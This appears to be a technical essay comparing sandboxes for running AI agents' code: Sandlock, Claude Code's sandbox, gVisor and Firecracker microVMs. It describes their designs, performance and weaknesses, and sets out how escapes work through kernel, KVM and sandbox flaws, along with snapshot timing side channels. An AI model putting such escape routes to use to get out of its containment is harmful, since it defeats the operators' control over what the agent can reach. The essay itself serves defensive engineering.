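Packages can run their own scripts during installation, so the first step may execute an attacker's code with network access. Neither step can read the rest of the home folder, including any SSH keys there. The attacker's code can still read the project and may be able to send data out through an allowed destination. It can also remain in `node_modules` until the tests load it, but by then it has no network access and cannot change the project. The tests keep a temporary folder because many tools fail without one.

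With Sandlock, a developer can run installation and testing as two commands with separate policies. If one script does both, the developer can write a function that Sandlock calls when the script tries to start the test runner, and that function withdraws network access for the rest of the run. Two separate commands are safer, because a hostile installation script could start its own code under a different name and keep network access.

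Claude Code applies the same file rules to every sandboxed command in a session, so the tests can write to the project just as the installation can. The network rules can be more precise in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. In this mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and approval gives only that command access to them.

Suppose the installation fails because the package cache is outside the writable folders, and the developer makes the whole home folder writable. An installation script could then add commands to `.bashrc`, which the shell runs outside the sandbox whenever the user opens a terminal. Granting access to the cache folder alone would have solved the problem. Access to a single file can be just as dangerous. For example, a command that can reach the socket through which programs control Docker can, in effect, control the host.

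A rule can also be too narrow. Some tests need a database that runs elsewhere on the same computer. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives each command a private version of `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself, so the tests cannot reach the database directly. Adding the database to the allowed domains rarely helps, because most database drivers don't use the proxy. Anthropic's solution is to run the test command outside the sandbox, where it has no file or network limits. But this gives any untrusted package the tests load the user's full access, which is worse than slightly widening the rule. Developers can avoid this by having the test command start its own database inside the sandbox, since a command can reach servers it starts.

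A policy with the right contents can still fail. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* shows how to block reading in the home folder and then restore access to the project with a rule for ".", the current folder. This works in the project's settings file, but in the user's general settings file "." refers to Claude Code's configuration folder, so the project stays blocked. That mistake is easy to notice. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes a more dangerous failure in Anthropic's sandbox runtime before version 0.0.16. An empty list of allowed domains should have blocked all traffic, but the runtime did not properly enforce the network sandbox. The test step above has an empty list, and tests that never try to connect would have passed without revealing the problem.

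### Speed on one workstation

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They first timed `/bin/echo`, a program that prints its input and exits, and took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker took 44 times as long, or roughly 260 milliseconds. At 30 commands a minute, Sandlock would add about 0.15 seconds of waiting each minute and Docker almost eight. The comparison assumes a new container for every command, however. An agent that keeps one container open and runs all its commands there avoids most of Docker's delay, although the commands then share whatever earlier ones left behind. (The paper also lists approximate startup times for gVisor and Firecracker, but the benchmark did not include them.)

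The test of sustained work sent 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. The medians of five runs were 75,200 writes and 74,200 reads a second under Sandlock, and 75,500 writes and 73,900 reads a second without it. These differences are within the normal variation between runs. Redis in Docker ran at about 76% of the unconfined speed.

The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, which the kernel checks by itself. A policy that names particular servers is slower because the supervisor handles every message the program sends. In a test with short messages, this raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. The delay is negligible for an agent that waits 100 milliseconds or more for a language model's reply, but it could matter to a program that exchanges many small messages with a local service. Wang and Zheng did not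 time a large build with file changes redirected into a separate layer, where the supervisor would handle many file operations.

Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten checks of its rules, which included attempts to read a forbidden file, contact a forbidden server and exceed a memory limit. These checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but they do not test Sandlock against someone trying to break it. Python, Node.js, `make` and the test runner `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

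### A sound kernel and a correct policy

Wang and Zheng assume that the host kernel has no exploitable flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code from several tenants. The rules remove some of the kernel's attack surface, but a program that compiles and tests software needs access to much of it. Claude Code's sandbox removes particularly little. On Linux, its optional seccomp filter blocks local sockets, but most other system calls still reach the host kernel.

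Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and will not run on older kernels, which lack some of the Landlock rules it needs. This is safer than Claude Code's default of continuing without a sandbox, but it excludes many existing machines. Landlock is still developing, and the Linux kernel documentation now shows it controlling UDP, a network protocol used for looking up domain names. Sandlock handles UDP through its supervisor.

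Some of Sandlock's resource limits are weaker than its file rules. Sandlock works without cgroups, so its supervisor adds up the memory that a program requests through certain system calls and stops the program if the total is too high. The total leaves out memory that grows in other ways, such as the main thread's stack. Wang and Zheng consider this adequate for a program with a bug, but say cgroups are stronger against one that tries to exhaust the machine's resources.

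On a developer's own computer, a tight policy limits the damage from a careless command, a malicious package or an injected instruction, and adds a few milliseconds to each command. The developer has to write the policy, which requires knowing which files and servers each tool needs. The policy does not protect against an exploit for a system call that it must allow, such as the one that opens a file.

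## gVisor: a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor, Google's user-space kernel, handles a program's system calls itself, so even permitted calls are not passed to the host kernel. The program can still open files, start other programs and connect to servers, but only gVisor makes calls to the host kernel. It runs as an ordinary process and uses a much smaller set of system calls than it offers the program.

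Most people use gVisor through `runsc`, a program that starts containers. It can replace `runc`, which Docker uses by default, so most existing container images run unchanged.

### The Sentry, the Gofer and the platform

The Sentry acts as the sandbox's kernel. It reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems, signals and networking in the Go programming language. It also keeps its own list of processes. According to gVisor's developers, when a program requests its process number, the Sentry gets it from this list without calling the host. A program that requests the kernel log receives joke messages, such as "Digging up root...", because the sandbox has no real log.

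The Gofer is a separate process outside the sandbox that controls access to the container's files. Google first used gVisor for its own services, some of which kept files on remote storage. The design assumes that an attacker may take over the Sentry, so Google kept the keys to that storage out of the sandbox and had the Gofer fetch the files. Ranjan explains in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) that the public version copied this arrangement, even though its files are on the same machine.

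The platform catches the program's system calls and hands them to the Sentry. gVisor supports two platforms, systrap (the default) and KVM. Systrap also works inside an ordinary virtual machine because, unlike KVM, it needs no virtualisation features. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on a physical machine and systrap inside a virtual machine, where KVM is slower because one layer of virtualisation has to run inside another. Older guides also describe ptrace, a platform gVisor no longer supports.

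### Opening and reading a file

Suppose a program opens and reads `sales.csv` in a folder that the operator has shared from the host. Before the program starts, the Gofer opens the folder and gives the Sentry a file descriptor for it, which is a number that a process uses to refer to an open file or folder.

The program then executes the processor instruction for a system call. Under systrap, a seccomp filter stops the call, and the host kernel sends the program a signal instead. A small piece of gVisor code in the program's process handles the signal by writing the request into memory shared with the Sentry. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file tree and calls `openat` on the host, which opens the file relative to the folder's descriptor. The host returns a new descriptor to the Sentry, and the Sentry gives the program a descriptor number from its own table.

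When the program reads the file, the Sentry receives the request in the same way, makes a read call on its own descriptor and copies the data into the program's memory. The program's two calls lead to one `openat` and one read on the host, plus any calls gVisor makes to coordinate its own threads. The Sentry builds both host calls, so the program cannot pass its own arguments to the host kernel.

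The Sentry can handle many requests with less help from the host. If two programs in the sandbox exchange data through a pipe, the data stay in the Sentry, which may need the host only to pause or wake a thread. If a program connects to a server, the Sentry's network code builds the packets and writes them to a virtual network device. By default, a seccomp filter blocks the Sentry from calling `connect` on the host, although programs in the sandbox can call `connect` freely.

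This design also avoids the race that Sandlock has to prevent, because the original call never continues and an attacker has no approved call to alter.

### Rules for the Sentry's code

gVisor's *Security Model* sets out three rules. The Sentry passes no system call straight through to the host, so each supported call has its own implementation, which is unlikely to contain the same bug as Linux. The developers implement only widely used functions and leave out many specialised commands for particular devices and file systems. They also keep the Sentry's own host calls to a short, explicit list, which covers tasks such as reading open files, setting timers and coordinating threads.

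Linux is mostly written in C, which lets a program write past the end of an array and corrupt whatever lies there. gVisor is written in Go, which checks array bounds and normally stops such a write. Go's `unsafe` package bypasses these checks, but a kernel cannot easily do without it. gVisor's developers allow the package only in files whose names end in `unsafe.go`, so reviewers know where to look for memory errors. They allow no C code and few outside libraries in the Sentry, which they test continuously with automatically generated inputs.

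### Why an escape usually needs two flaws

An attacker first needs a flaw in the Sentry that lets them run their own code there. This gives them only the Sentry's very limited privileges. *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (Voznika, 2020) describes how the Sentry is confined by a cgroup, empty namespaces, an unprivileged user account and a seccomp filter that checks the type and arguments of each system call. The filter stops the attacker from starting a program on the host. Voznika argues that a compromised Sentry has less freedom than an uncompromised ordinary container.

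To reach the host, the attacker needs a second flaw, either in a host call that the filter allows or in something the Sentry already has open. Voznika's main concern is the Sentry's connection to the network device. Normally a program controls only the contents of its packets, but an attacker inside the Sentry could send whole packets of any form to the host's network code.

The second layer has weakened for files since Voznika wrote. In 2020 the Sentry had to ask the Gofer to open each file. In June 2023 gVisor made a faster method, directfs, the default. The Sentry can now call `openat` itself, and it holds privileges that override ordinary file permissions. It still cannot leave the folders the Gofer has given it, because the filter only allows `openat` calls with an option that prevents them from following symbolic links (files that point to other paths). Ranjan acknowledges that gVisor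 now depends less on the filter and more on Linux's own separation of file systems.

Operators can switch directfs off. The developers of Dangerzone, a tool that converts suspicious documents into safe PDFs, did so in 2024 because they did not need the speed, according to the project's *Commit graph*. This seems sensible for a sandbox that handles a few files from strangers. A coding agent that opens thousands of source files would lose more speed in exchange for the extra protection.

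Some attacks need only one flaw. Hostile code still runs directly on the processor, and the host kernel has to respond when that code triggers an interrupt or a memory fault. gVisor's developers cite a flaw called POPSS, which an attacker could exploit with processor instructions alone and which also affected the Xen hypervisor. gVisor offers little defence against such flaws or against side channels. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod share one Sentry. A single flaw in that Sentry could let one container take over the others, so each tenant needs a separate pod.

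### The vulnerability record

Voznika describes CVE-2020-14386, a Linux flaw that allowed escapes from ordinary containers. A Linux program can receive network packets through a block of memory it shares with the kernel, and it can reserve spare space before each packet. The kernel added the size of this space to other lengths and stored the sum in a 16-bit number. If the program reserved a very large space, the sum wrapped around to a small value, and the kernel wrote up to 10 bytes, which the attacker could control, in front of the shared block. The attack required permission to create raw sockets, which give a program access to whole network packets. Docker grants that permission by default.

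The attack failed in gVisor because the Sentry does not implement this way of receiving packets. gVisor also disables raw sockets unless an administrator enables them. Google Cloud's *gVisor* reported that the flaw did not affect customers of its gVisor-based products. The case supports the design, but part of the protection came from a missing feature. Missing features make some programs fail in gVisor, but they also leave less code for an attacker to use.

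releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor* lists four flaws in gVisor itself. The earliest was in the outer layer. Until August 2018, the Sentry's filter allowed `renameat`, a call that renames files, and an attacker could use it to rename files on the host. The second flaw, also from 2018, let an ordinary process read and change the memory of processes running as root, the administrator account, in the same sandbox. justi.cz (2018), which published the attack, stressed that root inside gVisor gives no access to the host. The third let a root user with permission to mount volumes crash the sandbox, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-7258* (2024).

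The most recent is CVE-2025-2713, a flaw in `runsc` published in March 2025. According to GCVE (2025), a process started with root-like permissions and kept them until it first created another process, which let an unprivileged user read restricted files during that time. Google rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rates it 7.8. They also disagree about when it was fixed. Google lists the release of 19 March 2025 as unaffected, while the US database counts only versions before 25 March 2024 as vulnerable. Debian's *CVE-2025-2713* marks a package from July 2024 as fixed, which fits the earlier date. By either account, the March 2025 release and anything newer are safe from this flaw.

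Go's memory checks would not have prevented the `renameat` mistake or the 2025 flaw, because both were errors about what to permit. Four entries in eight years is few for a kernel, though that may be partly because few people study gVisor compared with Linux.

### What interception costs

Code that only calculates runs at full speed in gVisor, because the processor executes its instructions directly. Reading memory is also no slower once the Sentry has set it up. However, gVisor slows down system calls. A video converter makes few of them for the work it does, while a compiler that opens thousands of small files or a database that answers tiny requests makes many.

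Systrap reduced this delay when it replaced ptrace as the default in 2023. Ptrace was slow because it used a Linux debugging feature that handed control to the Sentry at every call. Systrap passes requests through shared memory and can rewrite the program as it runs. On x86 processors, a system call usually takes two instructions, seven bytes in total, one to set the call's number and one to make the call. gVisor can replace both with a jump to its own code (Bogomolov, 2023, *Releasing Systrap*). Later calls from the same place skip the seccomp filter and the signal. At its release, systrap could not do this on ARM processors.

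Before systrap existed, engineers at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, measured the overhead of switching in production. Most of their applications made fewer than 200,000 system calls a second and spent about 2 to 3% of their processor time on the switch (gVisor, 2021). The delay mattered more for requests that passed through a long chain of services or involved many database queries. Most of the charts in gVisor's *Performance Guide* still show the old ptrace platform, so they are unreliable for judging current speed.

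Changes to file handling have helped too. Ranjan's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) describes a layer, now on by default, that keeps changes to the container's own files inside the sandbox instead of sending each one to the Gofer. Directfs speeds up access to folders shared from the host, which the overlay does not cover. In Ranjan's tests on such folders, directfs more than doubled the speed of looking up a file's details, and it cut the time taken by realistic workloads by 12% and the time to load Ruby, a programming language, by 17%. These figures compare gVisor with its own earlier method, so they do not measure how far it still lags behind an ordinary container.

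gVisor's *Filesystem* describes a read-only image format, EROFS, that the Sentry maps into its memory and reads without any host calls. An operator can also configure the Sentry to assume that nothing else will change a shared folder, so that it stops rechecking the folder on the host. That setting would suit a fixed dataset but would be unsafe for a project folder that a developer is editing at the same time, because the sandbox could use old copies of the files and even corrupt them.

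### Linux features that are missing or differ

A Linux program may depend on details of Linux that the Sentry omits or implements incorrectly. The best evidence comes from Tencent, a Chinese technology company that runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents on software repositories. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 74,379 coding tasks from ten datasets under both `runc` and gVisor, then fixed the problems they found and reran the tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that passed overall and in three of the datasets.

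| Dataset | Tasks | `runc` | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten datasets | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing `runc` with gVisor now causes almost no loss of correctness. The overall figures support this for their own tasks, but they used the same tasks to find the faults and to measure the improvement. A team with different software may meet faults that Tencent's tasks never triggered, and the 1.6-point gap before the fixes is a rough guide to how common those might be. The totals also combine gains and losses, since gVisor scored higher than `runc` on some datasets but still passed about 65 fewer tasks on Multi-SWE-RL.

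One of the faults affected tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions open. gVisor's version of `poll`, a call that waits for activity on files or connections, changed a value that Linux leaves alone. This made tmux retry the call endlessly and use 96.6% of a processor core in each agent's container, compared with almost nothing under `runc`. gVisor also lacked `copy_file_range`, which copies data between files, so 16 tests of the file-sharing program Syncthing failed. Other programs looked for system information files that did not exist in gVisor. A few such fixes produced most of the improvement, and some of them each repaired hundreds of tasks. gVisor has adopted more than ten of the fixes.

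Some failures only appeared to be caused by gVisor. One Android project's tests often failed under gVisor because one build task was deleting a folder while another was still writing to it. The same command also failed in five of seven runs under `runc`. Slower system calls in gVisor made the collision more likely, and running the two tasks separately prevented it. Tan and colleagues therefore rerun any failing command under `runc` before they attribute the failure to the sandbox. They use AI agents to read the logs and source code for thousands of differing results, and engineers review the proposed fixes. This work matters in training because a failure caused by the sandbox could lead to a model's correct solution being marked wrong.

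### GPU calls that reach the host driver

Programs control a graphics processor (GPU) through `ioctl`, a system call that carries device-specific commands to a driver in the kernel. gVisor's nvproxy component copies the details of each supported command into the Sentry and sends the command on to the host's NVIDIA driver, because rewriting that driver in Go would be a huge task. gVisor's *GPU Support* says this adds negligible delay to programs that spend most of their time on the GPU.

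nvproxy is an exception to the rule against passing calls through. If the driver has a flaw in a command that nvproxy forwards, a program in the sandbox can trigger it without first breaking the Sentry. The seccomp filter still blocks commands that nvproxy does not support, and the rest of the host kernel remains protected. By default, nvproxy allows only computing and basic management functions. An operator who turns on graphics or video exposes more of the driver.

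nvproxy must also know the exact layout of the data in each command, which NVIDIA can change from one driver version to the next. gVisor therefore supports only certain driver versions and requires an exact match. It drops old drivers when Google's Kubernetes service does. An operator can force gVisor to run with an unsupported driver, but the developers advise against it, because driver updates often fix security flaws. Most programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, run under systrap. On the KVM platform, one CUDA function for allocating memory is unreliable.

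### Use in claude.ai and Google Kubernetes Engine

In the chat application claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. The user's own computer is not at risk, so Anthropic concentrates on protecting its infrastructure and keeping tenants isolated from each other. Anthropic reasoned that gVisor had already withstood capable attackers for years, so before launch it mainly reviewed the security of the newer software it had built around gVisor. Anthropic reports that gVisor has been dependable and that the company's most consequential failure came from a network proxy it wrote for another product.

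Google offers gVisor to customers of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its Kubernetes service. In May 2026 it made Agent Sandbox, a GKE product for running agents and their code, generally available with gVisor support. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google also uses gVisor to secure Gemini, its own family of AI models. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, say that one cluster can allocate 300 sandboxes a second, with 90% of them ready within 200 milliseconds. These sandboxes come from a pool that Google has started in advance, so the 200-millisecond figure is not a cold-start time.

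GKE customers can also choose microVMs. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* lists a start time of under 200 milliseconds for gVisor and one to two seconds for a microVM. Each microVM adds a fixed overhead of a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory, which comes to 25 cores and nearly 13 GiB for 100 pods. gVisor's overhead varies with use, and Google describes its base memory as low without giving a number.

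Other differences follow from the design. GKE's microVMs support neither GPUs nor TPUs (Google's own AI processors), while gVisor supports certain models of both. Only gVisor lets a customer save an idle agent's sandbox and resume it later, according to Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots*. Google suggests microVMs for programs that need all of Linux or make many small system calls. By default, a gVisor pod cannot read the metadata that the machine holds about its cluster, but a microVM pod can unless the customer adds a network rule to block it. Switching to a microVM for stronger isolation could therefore expose that metadata.

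### Virtualisation hardware and the case for virtual machines

gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safe. A virtual machine also needs software on the host. Some of its virtual devices may run partly in the host kernel, and their code can be more complex than that of a simple system call. The virtual machine monitor often runs without a sandbox of its own, so an attacker who takes it over may gain wide access to the host. gVisor's KVM platform uses the same processor features with no virtual devices, and its safety still rests mainly on the Sentry and the layers around it.

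gVisor's developers are right that hardware alone doesn't make a virtual machine secure. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reports a 16-year-old bug in KVM, Januscape, that lets code in a virtual machine attack the host kernel. But people who recommend virtual machines also value the guest kernel, which handles most system calls itself and sends the host only a few simple requests. A guest kernel with a virtual disk requests only blocks of data from the host, whereas the Sentry with directfs requests individual files, which exposes more of the host's file-system code to attack. An operator can also confine the virtual machine monitor, which partly answers the developers' objection.

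An attacker with root inside a virtual machine can send commands directly to the virtual devices, so a single flaw in KVM may be enough to reach the host. An attacker with root inside gVisor still has to break the Sentry. But the Sentry is a large program that reimplements much of Linux, while a microVM's few devices need far less code and so are likely to have fewer flaws. The number of flaws an attacker needs therefore does not by itself determine which is safer.

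Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* states that microVMs isolate code more strongly than gVisor because each pod has its own virtual machine and guest kernel. gVisor's developers call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", though they object to their cost. Google created gVisor and offers both on GKE, so it has no obvious reason to understate gVisor's strength. A well-configured microVM therefore seems the safer choice for hostile code that needs no GPU.

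gVisor's advantage is that it works where a microVM cannot. Tan and colleagues chose it partly because it runs inside rented virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need physical servers. GKE shows that this is too strict, since its microVMs run inside other virtual machines, but the provider has to support that arrangement and Januscape is a particular danger where it does. Running gVisor inside a virtual machine also adds a boundary around it. An attacker who breaks out of gVisor on GKE lands in the customer's virtual machine, with access to every other sandbox there, and would need another flaw to reach the physical host.

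## Firecracker: a small virtual machine for each task

Firecracker runs a program on a real Linux kernel, so it avoids the differences between Linux and gVisor's Sentry that made some of Tencent's coding tasks fail. Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote it for Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on demand. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), Lambda previously ran each program in a container and gave each customer separate virtual machines. With containers, AWS had to choose between blocking more system calls and supporting more programs, and the fixed-size virtual machines were hard to fill without waste. AWS ruled out isolates because Lambda accepts any Linux program. It wanted a virtual machine for each program, but some programs had only 128 MB of memory, and a typical virtual machine took seconds to start.

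### How the processor runs a guest

The virtual machine monitor reserves part of its own memory for the guest and loads the guest kernel into it. It then starts a thread for each virtual processor, and each thread calls KVM to run the guest. KVM loads the guest's saved state and switches the physical processor into guest mode.

Guest mode has its own privileged and restricted levels. The guest kernel runs at the privileged level and the untrusted program at the restricted one. When the program makes a system call, the processor switches directly to the guest kernel without involving the host. A program that makes many system calls therefore usually slows down less in a virtual machine than in gVisor.

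Some events force the processor out of guest mode, such as the guest using a virtual device or a timer going off on the physical machine. On such an exit, the processor saves the guest's state and runs KVM's code on the host. KVM handles many exits itself and then re-enters the guest. If an exit needs the monitor, KVM returns control to the monitor's thread, which handles the event and then calls KVM to resume the guest.

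A second set of page tables keeps the guest out of the host's memory. Normally, programs use virtual addresses, and the processor looks up the real location of the data in page tables that the kernel maintains. A guest kernel maintains such tables too, but they lead only to positions in the guest's own memory. The processor then looks up each position in a second set of tables, which KVM maintains and the guest cannot change. A hostile guest kernel can write anything in its own tables but still cannot reach another guest's data, because KVM's tables for the hostile guest contain no entry that leads there. An access with no entry in KVM's tables causes an exit, and KVM either supplies a page of memory or treats the access as a request to a device.

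The double lookup takes longer. With four levels of tables, an ordinary lookup reads up to four entries. In a guest, the processor must find each of the guest's four entries through KVM's tables, which takes four reads plus one for the entry itself. Translating the final position takes four more, for a total of 4 × 5 + 4 = 24 reads. The processor caches recent translations, so most memory accesses skip the lookup, but programs that access scattered locations in a large amount of memory can slow down noticeably.

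The guest kernel fetches the sales figures from disk by writing a request into memory it shares with the monitor, listing the blocks to read and where to put them. It then writes to a special address, which causes an exit. KVM wakes the monitor's disk thread and resumes the guest at once. The disk thread reads the blocks into the guest's memory from the disk image, which is an ordinary file on the host. KVM then signals the guest that the data have arrived. This use of shared memory follows an open standard called virtio.

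### What the host kernel still does

A microVM is an ordinary process to the host kernel. The host's scheduler decides when each virtual processor runs, and its memory manager allocates each page of physical memory when the guest first uses it. Network packets leave through a virtual network card connected to the host's network code, and disk requests go through the host's storage code. An administrator can list microVMs with `ps` and stop one with `kill`.

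AWS relied on Linux for these tasks because good schedulers take decades to write and its staff already knew the tools. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that the guest's isolation therefore depends on more code. KVM alone had about 120,000 lines in 2020. They argue that the exposure is smaller than it looks because, in their experience, a monitor mostly uses frequently used kernel code, where earlier research found only 3% of kernel bugs. The argument is good for the scheduler and the disk path but weaker for KVM, where a hostile guest can trigger unusual exits on purpose. Januscape showed that KVM does have serious flaws.

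### A small monitor and a jailer

Before Firecracker, most projects of this kind used QEMU, a general-purpose monitor with more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 virtual devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines in 2020. AWS built it from crosvm, the monitor Google wrote for Chrome OS, and removed much of the code, including the USB and graphics devices. Firecracker and crosvm are both written in Rust, whose compiler rejects most of the memory errors that C allows.

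The 2020 version of Firecracker had a network card, a disk, a serial port and a partial keyboard controller. The disk device took about 1,400 lines of code and the keyboard controller fewer than 50. Firecracker also left out the BIOS, the start-up software of a normal PC, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). The guest gets a virtual disk instead of a shared folder, which keeps most of the host's file-system code out of its reach. Firecracker's website lists five emulated devices, and operators can now also add a source of random numbers, persistent memory, and ordinary memory that expands while the machine runs.

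The monitor limits how many disk and network operations each guest can perform per second. This stops a busy guest from slowing other guests and caps the processor time the host spends on each guest's requests.

Before the guest boots, a small program called the jailer confines the monitor to limit what an attacker can do if they take it over through a bug in one of its devices. The jailer removes the monitor's administrator rights, puts it in separate process and network namespaces, and restricts it to a folder with little more than the Firecracker program and the guest's disk image. A seccomp filter limits the monitor to 24 system calls, whereas QEMU can need up to 270. The filter also checks the calls' arguments and allows 30 `ioctl` commands, most of them for controlling KVM.

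An attacker who takes over a jailed monitor would therefore need a second flaw, in the part of the host kernel that those few calls can reach. This protection applies only if the operator starts Firecracker through the jailer, and it does not help against a flaw in KVM.

### Boot times and memory in 2020

Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker started a program in under 125 milliseconds, created up to 150 microVMs a second on one host and added less than 5 MB of memory to each. They tested it on a physical server with 48 cores and 384 GB of memory, giving each guest one virtual processor and 256 MB. They timed startup until the guest kernel launched its first process, and they left out a network card, which would have added about 20 milliseconds. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to boot than AWS's stripped-down one, partly because it waited for old devices that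 Firecracker does not have.

Start-up in Lambda took longer than in the test. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) puts it at about 200 milliseconds, including setting up the network and starting a few background programs. The customer's program then had to load and initialize.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Guest kernel reaches its first process, in the 2020 tests | Under 125 ms |
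| Boot in Lambda, with network and background programs | About 200 ms |
| Loading and preparing the customer's program | 20 ms to 60 s |

A cold start also includes the steps in the last two rows, so it takes longer than the 125-millisecond boot. For a Java program that loads a large framework, the boot is only a small part of the cold start.

The researchers' memory figure covers only what the monitor used beyond the memory they had assigned to the guest. It excludes the guest kernel's memory, which comes out of the guest's share. Firecracker used about 3 MB, QEMU about 131 MB, and Cloud Hypervisor, another Rust monitor that shares code with Firecracker, about 13 MB. A thousand small guests would need about 3 GB for their monitors under Firecracker and about 131 GB under QEMU.

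Disk access was the weak point. The server's disks could handle more than 340,000 small reads a second, but a Firecracker guest could do only about 13,000 because the monitor processed requests one at a time. Writes looked fast partly because Firecracker did not yet force data onto the disk when a program asked it to. AWS expected to fix both problems.

Firecracker's website still gives almost the same three headline figures, so they describe the design better than they describe any current service. Startup times vary widely among recent products. In January 2026 the hosting company Fly.io introduced Sprites, Firecracker machines for coding agents that keep their files between sessions. Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers* reports that a Sprite comes online in one to twelve seconds. AWS released its own product for AI-generated code, Lambda MicroVMs, in June. AWS's *Run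 isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* calls its launches "near-instant" but gives no number. These launches restore saved machines, so they are not cold starts.

### Keeping machines ready

A warm pool is a set of microVMs that the operator has already booted. Each request takes one, and the operator boots a replacement in the background. On average, the pool must hold as many machines as users request during one boot. At 80 requests a second, that means 10 machines if each boots in 125 milliseconds, but 160 if each takes two seconds. If an idle machine occupies 256 MB, the smaller pool uses 2.5 GB of memory and the larger one 40 GB. Fast booting therefore saves money even when users never wait for a boot. Real pools need spare capacity because requests arrive in bursts.

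Agache and colleagues estimate that memory makes up about 40% of the cost of a server, so an idle virtual machine should cost about 40% as much as a busy one if other virtual machines can use its processor time. AWS promises virtual machines more processor time and memory in total than the server has, because it assumes that few will need their full share at once. It has run Lambda with ten times as much promised as available.

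Lambda also reuses a microVM for up to 12 hours to handle later requests to the same program. As with a reused isolate, data from one request can remain during the next, so a service that runs generated code for many users needs a fresh microVM for each user.

### Restoring a saved machine

A snapshot is a saved copy of a running machine's memory, processor state and devices. The operator boots a guest once, loads Python and the usual libraries, and saves a snapshot. Later machines start from that point. Brooker and colleagues restored a Firecracker snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. AWS's Lambda MicroVMs start from snapshots. A developer supplies a Dockerfile, the list of instructions normally used to build a container, and AWS builds the image, starts the application and saves a snapshot. AWS can also suspend an idle session and restore it when the next request arrives, up to a total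 running time of eight hours.

The 4 milliseconds cover only the restart. A monitor can restore a guest quickly because it loads each page of memory only when the guest first uses it, so the first request may still wait for data from disk or another server. *Taming Serverless Cold Starts Through OS Co-Design* (2025) finds that overdue background work in the restored guest kernel also delays the user's program by competing with it for the processor.

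Memory use is the larger problem. Clones on one host could in principle share each page of a snapshot until one of them changes it. But *Aquifer* (2026) reports that a restored microVM writes to almost every page it accesses, so each clone soon needs its own copy of nearly every page it uses.

Storage raises a similar problem. Snapshots of different programs contain many of the same pages, since most include the same kernel and system libraries. In *SnapShare*, Kondrashov, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17 programs and found that duplicates took up 43.9% of the stored data. Keeping one copy of each page would save that space, but a tenant could then put a guessed page in its own snapshot and time the restore. A fast restore would reveal that another tenant already had the same page, which could confirm a guess about a secret. AWS Lambda therefore shares nothing between tenants' snapshots.

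SnapShare, built on Firecracker, shares a page between tenants only if it exactly matches one from a source the provider has approved, such as the standard guest kernel. All other pages stay separate, even when they are identical. This cut remote storage by 39% and the local cache by 38%, compared with a system that shares nothing between tenants. Sharing every identical page would have saved only slightly more. The provider has to accept that tenants may learn which approved software their neighbours use.

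Agents also make it hard to decide what to save in a snapshot, because their code may need any of many packages. A snapshot that contains them all is large and slow to load, while a small one leaves some packages still to be installed. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of small snapshots, chosen by studying past workloads, that together cover most of the code agents write.

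### Clones with the same secrets

Clones start with identical memory, so values that should be unique can repeat. Python's `random` module picks a seed when a program loads it and calculates every later number from that seed. If the operator takes the snapshot after that, every clone produces the same "random" numbers. Two users' sandboxes might then give the same ID to different records. Encryption can also fail, because the widely used AES-GCM method is insecure if two clones encrypt different messages with the same key and the same nonce, a number meant to be used only once.

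Renewing the guest kernel's random seed solves part of the problem. A hypervisor can give the guest an identifier, VmGenId, that changes when a snapshot is restored, and current Linux kernels then renew their seed. But a program that keeps its own random number generator, as many do for speed, keeps using the old seed. Brooker and colleagues proposed letting programs mark the memory that holds the seed, so that the kernel erases it before the snapshot. The program would find zeros there after the restore and request a new seed. Developers using Lambda MicroVMs may have to renew such values themselves, using hooks that AWS provides.

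Network connections need the same attention, because each is meant to have one client, not fifty copies of it. Clones also share a memory layout, which operating systems normally randomise to make bugs harder to exploit. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) points out that an attacker could learn the layout from one clone and use it against another, and suggests replacing snapshots regularly. A snapshot also saves whatever was in memory to a file, so it is safest to take it before the machine receives any password or key.

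### Physical servers and nested virtualisation

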